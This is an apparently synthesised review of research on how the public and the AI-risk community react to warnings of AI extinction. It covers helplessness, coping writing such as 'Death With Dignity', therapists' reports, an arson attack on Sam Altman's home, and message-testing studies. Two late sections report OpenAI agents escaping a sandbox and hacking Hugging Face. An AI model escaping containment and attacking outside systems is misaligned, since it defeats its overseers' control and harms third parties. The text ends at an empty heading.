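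*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* followed young people for a year, which no study of AI fears has done. Their average distress score barely changed, from 18.77 to 18.19. About 91% were worried about the effects of climate change, and 71.5% did not believe their own actions were making a difference. However, "hopeless" was among the feelings they reported least strongly, well below "powerless". Most apparently thought they couldn't do much about climate change but did not think the situation was hopeless.

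Some anxious people do freeze. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes this as "eco-paralysis", but adds that a growing body of research links climate anxiety with taking action, especially when people also have hope and ways of coping. This link doesn't show that anxiety causes action, because someone who joins a climate group will hear a lot of bad news and may become anxious as a result.

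### The nuclear precedent

Warnings about nuclear war are the closest precedent for warnings that AI might kill everyone. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how Americans thought about nuclear war. The typical person thought it would be horrific but was not very likely, seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. People who joined the antinuclear movement were more likely to think that citizens could make a difference. That fits the theory of collective efficacy, although campaigning may have given them that belief.

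In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Polls around the broadcast found little change in opinions on nuclear policy, though some people had expected the film to cause panic or turn the country against nuclear weapons. A film can briefly terrify people without changing the policies they support, particularly if they already knew that nuclear war would be terrible.

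### How far AI resembles these threats

In health research, the frightened person can usually do something about the threat alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccine, than when they recommended a repeated one. But a person who gives up chatbots does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and campaigning for regulation takes months or years and may fail. Climate change falls somewhere between health and AI, since planting a tree does a little good even if nobody else plants one.

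People also disagree far more about the remedy for AI than they do about vaccines. Even Coxon and Amodei, who largely agreed about the danger, proposed different remedies. Bigsby and Albarracín found that the most useful reassurance was evidence that the recommended action works, but this is the hardest reassurance for an honest person warning about AI to give. An enforced worldwide halt to building more capable systems would presumably prevent a superintelligence while it lasted, but it is unclear whether governments would agree to one, so people mainly lack collective efficacy.

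These two differences make a warning about AI more likely to end in avoidance or denial than a warning about tetanus. The third difference, past experience, partly works the other way. Most people have known someone with cancer, many have lived through a flood or a heatwave, and Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on a comparable scale. In Hickman and colleagues' survey, young people tended to be more worried in countries that climate change had hit harder, and Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires, was the most worried of the richer countries. Without comparable experience, many people will find it hard to believe that AI could cause extinction. But they also haven't spent years trying and failing to prevent it, so they have had little chance to learn that they are helpless.

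Nuclear war is the best comparison for AI catastrophe. It threatened everyone, individuals could not protect themselves, and any solution depended on rival governments. But people in the 1980s knew what a solution would look like, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed treaties limiting their weapons. If most people rarely thought about nuclear war, a similar response to AI seems a better first guess than mass despair.

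### Why so many worried people do nothing

Few of the Americans who told pollsters in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival have campaigned about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had already concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about extinction did not produce sustained mobilization.

Inaction is not by itself evidence of hopelessness, because most people never protest about most of the things that concern them. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that about 72% of Americans believe climate change is happening, but that many people who believe it fail to act. Someone who stays at home may seem helpless but be confident that a movement would succeed, reasoning that one more marcher won't change the result. Economists call this free riding.

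Helplessness may still explain some inaction. Some people probably believe the warnings, think about them often and see nothing that would help, like the Reddit user who saw AI as an uncontrollable force. We don't know how many there are, but the broad support for safety rules is some evidence that most people think some response could help. The campaigns against data centres also show that people who resent AI can organize when they have a particular building to oppose and a local council that could block it.

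Low salience is another explanation. In the poll for The Argument, most voters who thought extinction was likely did not name AI as a top-two issue. Two of the barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues propose would lower salience. People may avoid thinking about death, and they may see no connection between a story about superintelligence and their own lives.

The health evidence gives some reason to doubt that avoiding thoughts of death matters much. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, 89 of them from studies whose messages mentioned death. They tested three predictions from terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against reminders of their own mortality, and found support for none. But those messages were about deaths that people could do something to avoid.

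The remaining explanation is that many people don't really believe the warnings, even if they tell pollsters they do. Polls differ widely on how many Americans call extinction likely, which is one sign that opinions are not firm. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated a catastrophe as no more serious than present harms, which suggests that some answered without imagining the event. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Someone with this bias may accept that AI is improving but still find it absurd that it could become dangerous within a few years.

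So far, the evidence for low salience and weak belief is stronger than the evidence for helplessness. That may be because pollsters have often asked about priorities and probabilities but rarely about helplessness. Different people may do nothing for different reasons, and one person may have several. The three explanations still lead to different predictions.

| Main reason for doing nothing | What a survey should find | What should make people more likely to act |
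|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | They expect a catastrophe, think about it often and believe that no response would work | Evidence that similar action has worked before |
| Low salience | They expect a catastrophe but had hardly thought about it in the past week | A reminder when there is something to do |
| Weak belief | They give quite different probabilities when asked again a month later | Better evidence of the danger, or a source they trust more |

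Researchers could test the last column by recruiting people who say that extinction is likely and giving them all the same chance to act, such as phoning a legislator about a bill on AI safety. One group would first read about an earlier campaign that had changed a law. Others would get a reminder of the risk, new evidence of the danger, or nothing. The researchers would then count the calls rather than rely on stated intentions, because far fewer people may act than say they will, as in Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment.

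The groups would have to be large because few people phone legislators about anything, and the messages would be hard to keep separate. New evidence of danger also reminds people of the danger, and the story of a successful campaign may too. Coxon's resignation combined several of these messages. It drew the attention of people who rarely thought about extinction, and it came from someone they had more reason to believe than a stranger on a forum. If the main obstacle had been that people rarely thought about the danger or only weakly believed in it, calls and letters to Congress about AI should have risen sharply in the following weeks. Researchers could check this against the mail logs that congressional offices keep.

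## How have people who expect AI catastrophe coped with the belief?

Most people who tell pollsters that extinction is likely seem to give it little thought, but a small community of researchers and writers has thought about it for years. Many have kept working on the problem despite expecting to fail, and they have argued at length about how to stay motivated. Others describe burnout, tears or a loss of drive. Therapists now report similar worries among clients who don't work in AI research. Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal, so it shows the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

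### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, or even try very hard. He thought the chance of survival was so small that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and he could see why people might struggle to keep working to improve it.

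*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of Eliezer Yudkowsky's post, describes how people who care about survival but see no good way to achieve it often do nothing, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a big technology salary on short-term pleasures. Yudkowsky was trying to avoid this reaction.

Yudkowsky's solution was to change the goal. People should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, its log odds in bits are

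log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Doubling the odds of survival earns one bit of dignity. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns almost exactly as much dignity as one that raises it from 50% to about 67%, although the second adds about 167 times as much to the chance that anyone lives.

Research on helplessness suggests why measuring work by dignity might keep someone going. Yudkowsky thought survival was almost equally unlikely whatever anyone did, but on this scale any useful work adds some dignity. However, the scale gives equal credit for very unequal gains in the chance of survival, so it is a poor guide to how much of one's life to spend on the problem. Yudkowsky didn't use it that way himself. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed closer to even odds, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off.

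Readers had trouble telling how seriously to take the post. It appeared on April Fools' Day and ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Not all of MIRI's researchers were as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In a survey about a year earlier, three of the five who responded put the chance of catastrophe at 70% or less.

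### The argument against desperate acts

Yudkowsky spent much of the post arguing that people who expect everyone to die soon should still follow ordinary rules. He rejected the idea that one may as well assume a clever scheme will work because everyone is dead if it doesn't. He wrote that people who reason like this do it again with the next unpleasant fact, and soon they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. Their schemes also tend to do harm and take resources away from more sensible work.

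He opposed lying to keep people calm or to raise money, because people who have been deceived have no reason to trust the liar later, when the two need to cooperate. He also advised against wailing in the streets, because public panic would lead others to associate the belief with people who can't control themselves. He said anyone who needed to break down should do it in their bedroom or with a trusted friend.

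Part of the argument depends on desperate acts being futile. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would break their own ethical rules if doing so wouldn't even save the world. That won't deter someone who is sure that a violent plan *would* save it. His warning about overconfidence is more relevant to that person. He wrote that a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working in an unfamiliar field has no chance in real life. But overconfident people are the least likely to apply such a warning to themselves. When his imaginary questioner says that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around, Yudkowsky replies that he failed to teach them what he knows.

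Others in the community have used "Death With Dignity" to warn against extremism. In a discussion of *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky's later call for an international shutdown, a commenter supported treaties backed by force but added that this didn't make it "open season" on other extreme ideas. The commenter referred readers to the earlier post's questions and answers.

### Playing to win

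Critics of the post mainly objected that it would make people give up. One commenter wrote that, whatever the odds, aiming to die with dignity was emotionally the same as surrender. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but found the slogan depressing. He pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" brings up results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, so the phrase suggests accepting death rather than fighting it.

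Ladish took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and plays to limit the damage will usually lose. A good player instead works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one will come up, while knowing it probably won't. For AI, Ladish said this might mean looking for new approaches to alignment, finding talented researchers, or working on policies that would buy time.

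Commenters objected that a *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways an AI catastrophe could be avoided. Someone who can think of only one plan may assume it is the only hope, take terrible risks with it, and ruin chances they hadn't noticed. Another commenter imagined a hundred people each pursuing a different plan of this kind and getting in one another's way.

Ladish answered that having too few good plans was a bigger problem than having dangerous ones, and that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack killed more than a dozen people, so the example is not reassuring. He was more persuasive about the limits of his own advice, saying he was very confident that "dying with dignity" didn't work for him but less confident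 that his slogan would suit people in general.

Years earlier, Soares had taken a different approach in an essay about the state of the world in general. He wrote that many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" and feel obliged to match it to how bad things are. He thought this was a terrible plan, because a person's mood has perhaps a dozen settings at most and the world has billions of people and endless disasters, so an accurate meter would be stuck at maximum. He suggested setting it by the task at hand instead, so that someone can be grim when the work is hard and still enjoy a picnic afterward.

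Yudkowsky and Ladish were trying to keep people working, while Soares was trying to stop them from being miserable. A person may need help with only one of these, since a researcher can be very sad and still keep working. All three wrote from their own experience, and no experiment has compared their advice. A colleague of Yudkowsky's suggested trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works, which is probably the most sensible advice.

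### How the belief has changed people's lives

Some people describe serious distress. One LessWrong user wrote that Yudkowsky's post had brought them to tears and asked for mental health guidance. A podcast host who interviewed Yudkowsky warned listeners not to play the episode unless they were ready for an existential crisis, and said the interview had left him shaken. He also said he wanted to refute some of the claims, which could have been fear control, a term from the extended parallel process model, or a reasonable wish to check an alarming argument.

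Community members have kept writing about the problem in posts that link to Ladish's, including a guide to "confronting doom" from April 2022, a compilation of mental health resources from 2023 and a collection of approaches to confronting doom from April 2025. These posts suggest that people want help, but we can't tell from them how many are unwell.

Belief in a coming catastrophe has also affected people's life plans. A commenter on "Death With Dignity" expected to die soon, along with any children they might have, and found the thought motivating. They were considering giving up a well-paid job to work on preventing the catastrophe, but would probably go into art if the chance of success were literally zero. Tsimerman, the Fields medallist, moved into AI safety, and Coxon said that some former colleagues had looked at rural property.

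These reactions are very different. Changing careers to reduce a risk is the opposite of helplessness, and buying a house in the country is an attempt to protect oneself, even if a superintelligence would make it useless. Going into art because nothing can be done would be closer to hopelessness, though the commenter's plan doesn't sound especially sad.

We also can't tell how much of any decision was due to AI. Someone who says they are not having children because of AI might not have wanted them anyway, just as Lee Sedol had other reasons to retire from Go. And people who hold the belief but carry on studying, saving and raising families have little reason to post about it. To find out whether the belief harms people who work on AI risk, researchers would need to give standard depression and anxiety questionnaires to them and to people in equally demanding jobs. They would also need to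 repeat the questionnaires over time, because people who burn out may leave the field and be missed by a single survey.

### Whether talk of doom breeds despair

AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet have accused people who talk about doom of causing despair. People who expect catastrophe have themselves provided some evidence for this. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that "all your plans will fail".

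But that message is different from a warning that AI might kill everyone. The researcher already worked on alignment and presumably took the danger seriously. Being told that their work was useless discouraged them, as the theory of helplessness would predict. So LeCun and Chollet's criticism applies more strongly to claims that nothing will work than to claims that the danger is great.

Yudkowsky anticipated the criticism in his post. He accepted that some people might do unhelpful things after hearing his views, but said he had spent a long time trying not to panic anyone and it hadn't helped. He thought humanity's chances were better if people could discuss the matter plainly. His MIRI colleague added that high and low estimates of the risk are both factual claims, and that people should not have to meet a stricter standard to state a high one in public. The colleague argued that such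 a standard would make pessimists censor themselves and give everyone else a misleading picture of what experts think.

These are good arguments against hiding an honest opinion, but they don't justify every way of expressing it. A doctor telling a patient about a serious illness still chooses her words carefully and explains the treatment. The disagreement also depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. If the risk is negligible, people are losing sleep for nothing. If it is 10%, they may need the warning even though it causes some distress. That distress is not evidence about whether the forecast is true.

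### What therapists hear

By October 2026, therapists were describing fear of AI as a regular part of their work. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* draws on a New York Times report about Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* (2026) adds that she has practised for more than 17 years and that most of her clients are high achievers in the technology industry. They worry about their careers and about what AI will do to humanity.

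The same article describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom, and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for days. She compared it to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her whatever else she was doing. She said her mind tricked her into believing that she would somehow be safe if she kept thinking about the danger.

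News about AI seems to have fed a disorder she already had. Her distress was still real, but it is hard to say what would have happened without the news. She might have worried about a disease or a war instead.

Rachel Wood, a therapist in Colorado who trains other therapists on the effects of technology, asked a group of psychologists at an AI workshop in Oregon whether clients were bringing them existential concerns about AI. About half had heard such concerns from at least one client. People who attend a workshop about AI may be more likely than other therapists to have such clients, or to notice when AI comes up. Wood said that her own clients' anxiety was often mixed with grief over how fast and irreversibly things were changing, and that many people ask what value they still have to offer.

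Reports from elsewhere in the United States are similar. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), broadcast after Coxon's resignation, the married therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews said that more of their clients were anxious about AI. Justin Matthews thought much of this anxiety came from uncertainty about jobs. The Week expects the number of such clients to rise "exponentially", but none of these reports includes a count for even one year.

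The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, compared the feeling to depression about climate change. She said people sense that something is deeply wrong, but action may seem "futile, so the depression becomes diffuse". This is close to hopelessness and reasonably describes some people, but it may not apply widely. In the Australian study of climate distress, most of the young people doubted their own influence without feeling strongly hopeless.

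### Whether the therapists' advice works

The therapists advise people to spend less time on frightening content, act where they can, and think about what matters apart from success. Jenny Matthews suggested watching how much one reads about AI. Her husband added that people should look things up out of curiosity but not to calm a fear. The Week passes on advice to do what one can "in your own life or in public life", and the psychologist Yuxin Sun suggests asking which things one will never hand over to AI.

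Reading less should help people like the mother in New Hampshire, for whom thinking about the danger had become a compulsion. For others, it might be avoidance. Someone who never reads about AI will probably feel better but won't find out about a vote on AI safety. Justin Matthews's distinction is useful because it concerns why people read, not only how much.

Taking action where possible has better support, because helping to change a school's AI policy, for example, gives a person an experience of control, which is the remedy for helplessness under the 2016 theory. But action only helps if it has a visible result. Someone who writes twenty letters to legislators and gets no reply may end up more discouraged.

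The advice about values comes from Psychology Today, which The Week quotes. A goal is something a person can achieve, such as a professorship in mathematics, while a value is a way they want to live, such as trying to understand things or helping others to. AI may put the professorship out of reach, but the former student can still explain a proof to a friend. Lee did roughly this when he stopped competing and founded a Go academy. The advice is more useful for people who fear losing their work than for people who fear extinction, because extinction would also prevent them from living by their values. At most it can help them decide how to spend the time they have.

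Some of these ideas come from treatments tested for other kinds of anxiety. Randomized trials support cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to respond differently to worrying thoughts, for generalized anxiety disorder. They also support acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people identify their values and act on them even while anxious. But those trials tested whole courses of treatment, usually with a therapist, so they can't show that a tip from a news article works on its own. Trials in which people cut down on social media have had mixed results. Jenny Matthews also recommended a grounding exercise for moments of panic, in which people name five things they can see, four they can feel, and so on down to one they can taste. It may help someone through the panic, but it isn't meant to change what they expect from AI.

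The Week and CBS News cite no trials of this advice with people who are anxious about AI, and what works for other anxieties may not work as well for this one. Therapists often help clients test a frightening prediction, for instance by giving a speech and seeing that nobody laughs. Clients can't test a prediction of extinction this way, and therapists have no special knowledge of whether it is true. Fear that cancer will return is a closer comparison, because the danger is real and the patient can't remove it. In trials, therapy has reduced that fear without anyone having to promise that the cancer won't return.

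The New Hampshire woman's therapist similarly reminded her that some things were outside her control and that worrying about them wouldn't help. She had been acting as if her worry were protecting her, so she gave up only an effort that had never worked, though the advice may sound like teaching helplessness. The same advice might harm a campaigner who was about to phone a senator.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

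Authorities say that early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting an outside gate on fire. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. He also tried to break the building's glass doors with a chair, according to ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026). Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that nobody was hurt.

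California charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered gun and damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him.

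Prosecutors say the man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home was carrying a document that described AI as a danger to humanity, warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* quotes a passage in which the document's author wrote that anyone who urged others to kill must "lead by example". The man's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and said he is autistic and had been in a mental health crisis. WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026) reports that his parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

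By July, his lawyer was describing the crisis as acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defence was not requesting this at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Prosecutors want to show that he planned the attack, and the defence that he was ill. Both could be true, since a person with psychosis can still make plans, such as buying kerosene and booking a hotel. If the document is his, fear of extinction was one of the reasons he gave. That doesn't establish that any particular book, post or speaker led him to violence, or that he would have been peaceful if he had never heard of AI risk. Millions of people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone. Whoever wrote the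 quoted passages also seems to have believed that violence would achieve something, which doesn't suggest helplessness.

Organizations that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, said that the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous". A group can learn little about a stranger from a few dozen messages, but moderators have reason to follow up on the ambiguous ones.

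Altman responded with a blog post and a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", apparently after a critical magazine article about him. In the passages quoted in SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he also called fear and anxiety about AI justified, welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

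## How can AI risk be communicated without causing hopelessness?

People who warn about AI can probably make hopelessness less likely by saying what could prevent a catastrophe and who could do it. The evidence for this comes mainly from health research and one student's experiment, because researchers who test warnings about AI have measured concern, persuasiveness and support for laws, but not hopelessness. Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction.

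### Fearful and hopeful articles

In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger made the most direct comparison by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth read nothing. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article dealt only with the danger, the hopeful one also described promising work to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

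| What people were asked | How the articles changed the answers |
|---|---|
| How great the risk from AI is, from 1 to 7 | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Whether a federal agency should regulate AI, as one does for drugs | All three raised support, with no significant difference between them; the hopeful article had the highest average |
| Whether to pause some AI development for six months | The fearful article raised support most |
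| Whether they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised intentions slightly |

After the fearful article, 9% of readers gave extinction risk the maximum score, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. But readers found this article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear.

The hopeful article seems to have won support for regulation partly because its readers thought regulation would work. Feeling hopeful did not explain this support. People who felt more afraid were more likely to want regulation, and those who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause. This fits the extended parallel process model and suggests that communicators should try to convince people that a remedy works rather than cheer them up.

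Roniger wrote only one article of each kind, so something other than emotion, such as a clearer example, could have caused the differences. Asking readers how they felt helps a little, but Roniger didn't assign those feelings at random, and someone who already feared AI might have both felt more afraid and wanted a pause. Several articles of each kind, by different people, would make a much stronger test. Roniger describes the work as a first study over one summer, with too many tests, no robust hypotheses and somewhat messy statistics, and found it hard to draw solid recommendations from it.

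### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues compared topics instead of emotions. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

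Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and extinction. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose between messages helps rank ones they might otherwise all rate highly. But the scores are only relative, so the lowest-ranked message might still move people more than no message would. The scores also measure what people find compelling, not what they go on to do, and Battiston and colleagues found with their petitions that the two can differ widely.

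Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to zero, the midpoint of the scale. Different messages about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

The jobs theme has a weakness that the ranking doesn't show. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning might therefore prompt a bookkeeper to take an evening course instead of leaving her helpless, but not to join a campaign for regulation.

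Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. When asked about AI specifically, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Polls also find that around 60% are concerned about losing control of AI, so the level of concern doesn't easily explain why jobs beat extinction. A more plausible explanation is that people can more easily picture losing a job in their own lives.

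The researchers are not neutral. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they want to mobilize the public to demand regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to perform poorly. But they argue for campaigns about everyday harms, and this test is their main evidence that such campaigns would work better.

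### Whether thoughts of death put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to partly explain why extinction messages are weak. According to the theory, reminders of death frighten people, who defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should therefore catch people's attention, but most of them should then dismiss the warning.

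Some of the theory's best-known evidence has not replicated well. In the standard experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something like dental pain. After a delay, everyone rates an essay that criticizes their country, and those who wrote about death are expected to rate it more harshly. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) could not replicate a classic finding of this kind with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories, whether or not the original researchers had helped with the design. Their later estimate of the effect was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

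Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report five more failures. In one of their studies, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, a topic closer to AI warnings than one's own death is. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference.

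Published successes may also give too favourable a picture. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on how reminders of death combine with social norms. It found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished or chosen analyses that gave stronger ones. Correcting for this shrank the effect, in several cases until it was no longer statistically significant.

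The theory also predicts that people who are consciously thinking about death try to push the thought away, for instance by turning off the news, as *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains. This prediction matters most for warnings about AI, but none of this evidence tests it directly, because rating an essay after a delay doesn't measure avoidance. *Registered Replication Report*, which describes a successful replication with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, found that reminders of death do bring death to mind, most clearly when there is no delay, but this doesn't show that people then avoid the subject.

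Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI. Their own results give reason to doubt it, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and did better than messages about extinction. They also suggest that people find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced, which fits the results better. To test avoidance, researchers could give people either a warning about extinction or a neutral text, then let them choose between an article about AI risk and one about something else.

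### Is the public still indifferent?

In their November 2025 paper, Trippenbach and colleagues could reasonably describe the public as uninterested in extinction from AI. Few people searched for "AI extinction" online, and three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. When campaigners asked people in early 2023 to list three things that might cause human extinction within a century, fewer than 10% mentioned AI.

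The claim about attention is out of date. Forlini (2026) reports in the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Jacob Coxon's warning reached her group chat with other reporters, none of whom cover technology. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

The claim about mobilization may still be right. People can read a post, worry for an evening and do nothing more. In the June poll for The Argument, few voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Repeating that question after September would show whether the warnings had made AI a higher priority for voters or had only reached more people.

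Forlini thinks one reason the warning spread was that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) and hacked the website Hugging Face. If so, the events of 2026 partly support Trippenbach and colleagues, who objected to extinction messages because the danger had no precedent. Campaigners could now point to a small precedent.

### What makes a catastrophe believable

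Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how people reacted when a script about AI risk included the Hugging Face incident. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. The research firm ran two rounds, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

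In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described the incident instead. Most people had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering. Several mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

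The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm doesn't report how many people took part, and focus groups are usually too small to estimate how many people a message would persuade. Still, the finding is plausible, because an event that has happened is harder to dismiss than a forecast from someone who sells AI.

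The source of a warning matters too. *Paper Summary* describes an early test in which American and Dutch audiences generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. This is a drawback for campaigns that pay YouTube creators.

A story about one person can also make a danger easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed an individual victim and others gave statistics. All the stories increased concern, but those about individuals increased it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

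The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only purely hypothetical one, so people can worry about a danger that hasn't happened yet. This may not carry over to warnings about superintelligence, because most readers know what poison does but few can picture how a superintelligence would take over.

Ward's team also asked how controllable the risk seemed, but differences in perceived control did not explain why individual victims caused more concern. A vivid story can therefore increase fear without giving readers more reason to think that someone could prevent the harm. According to the study's summary, a story can also be too vivid, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have been for nuclear power.

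*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went further and made the reader the main character. Participants filled in a form about their lives, and software used the answers to begin a story in which a policy problem affected them. They continued the story for six or seven minutes, while an AI model suggested the next few words whenever they paused. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites, so neither experiment was about AI risk.

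The table shows how much writing the personal story changed people's answers, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the problem felt, compared with reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close it felt, compared with writing about something unrelated | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading an expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
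| Support for policy, compared with writing about something unrelated | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The stories reliably made both problems feel closer, but they changed opinions about satellites much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on funding. Participants answered all the questions immediately after the writing, so the effects may not have lasted.

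Participants' complaints are useful to anyone writing about AI. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others doubted the 14-month wait, though it had helped some people imagine the consequences. About 13% of the complaints in the science experiment came from people who became absorbed in their own predicament and paid less attention to funding as a political issue. In the satellite experiment, some said the story didn't explain how better policy could have prevented the attack.

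The last two complaints matter most for avoiding hopelessness. Someone who imagines a day without satellites can plan to keep some cash at home, and many participants did rehearse what they would do, but someone who spends six minutes imagining their family's death from AI has no similar precaution to plan. Making extinction feel closer without describing a way to prevent it could leave some readers more frightened and no better able to act.

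### Humanlike wording and a doomsday packet

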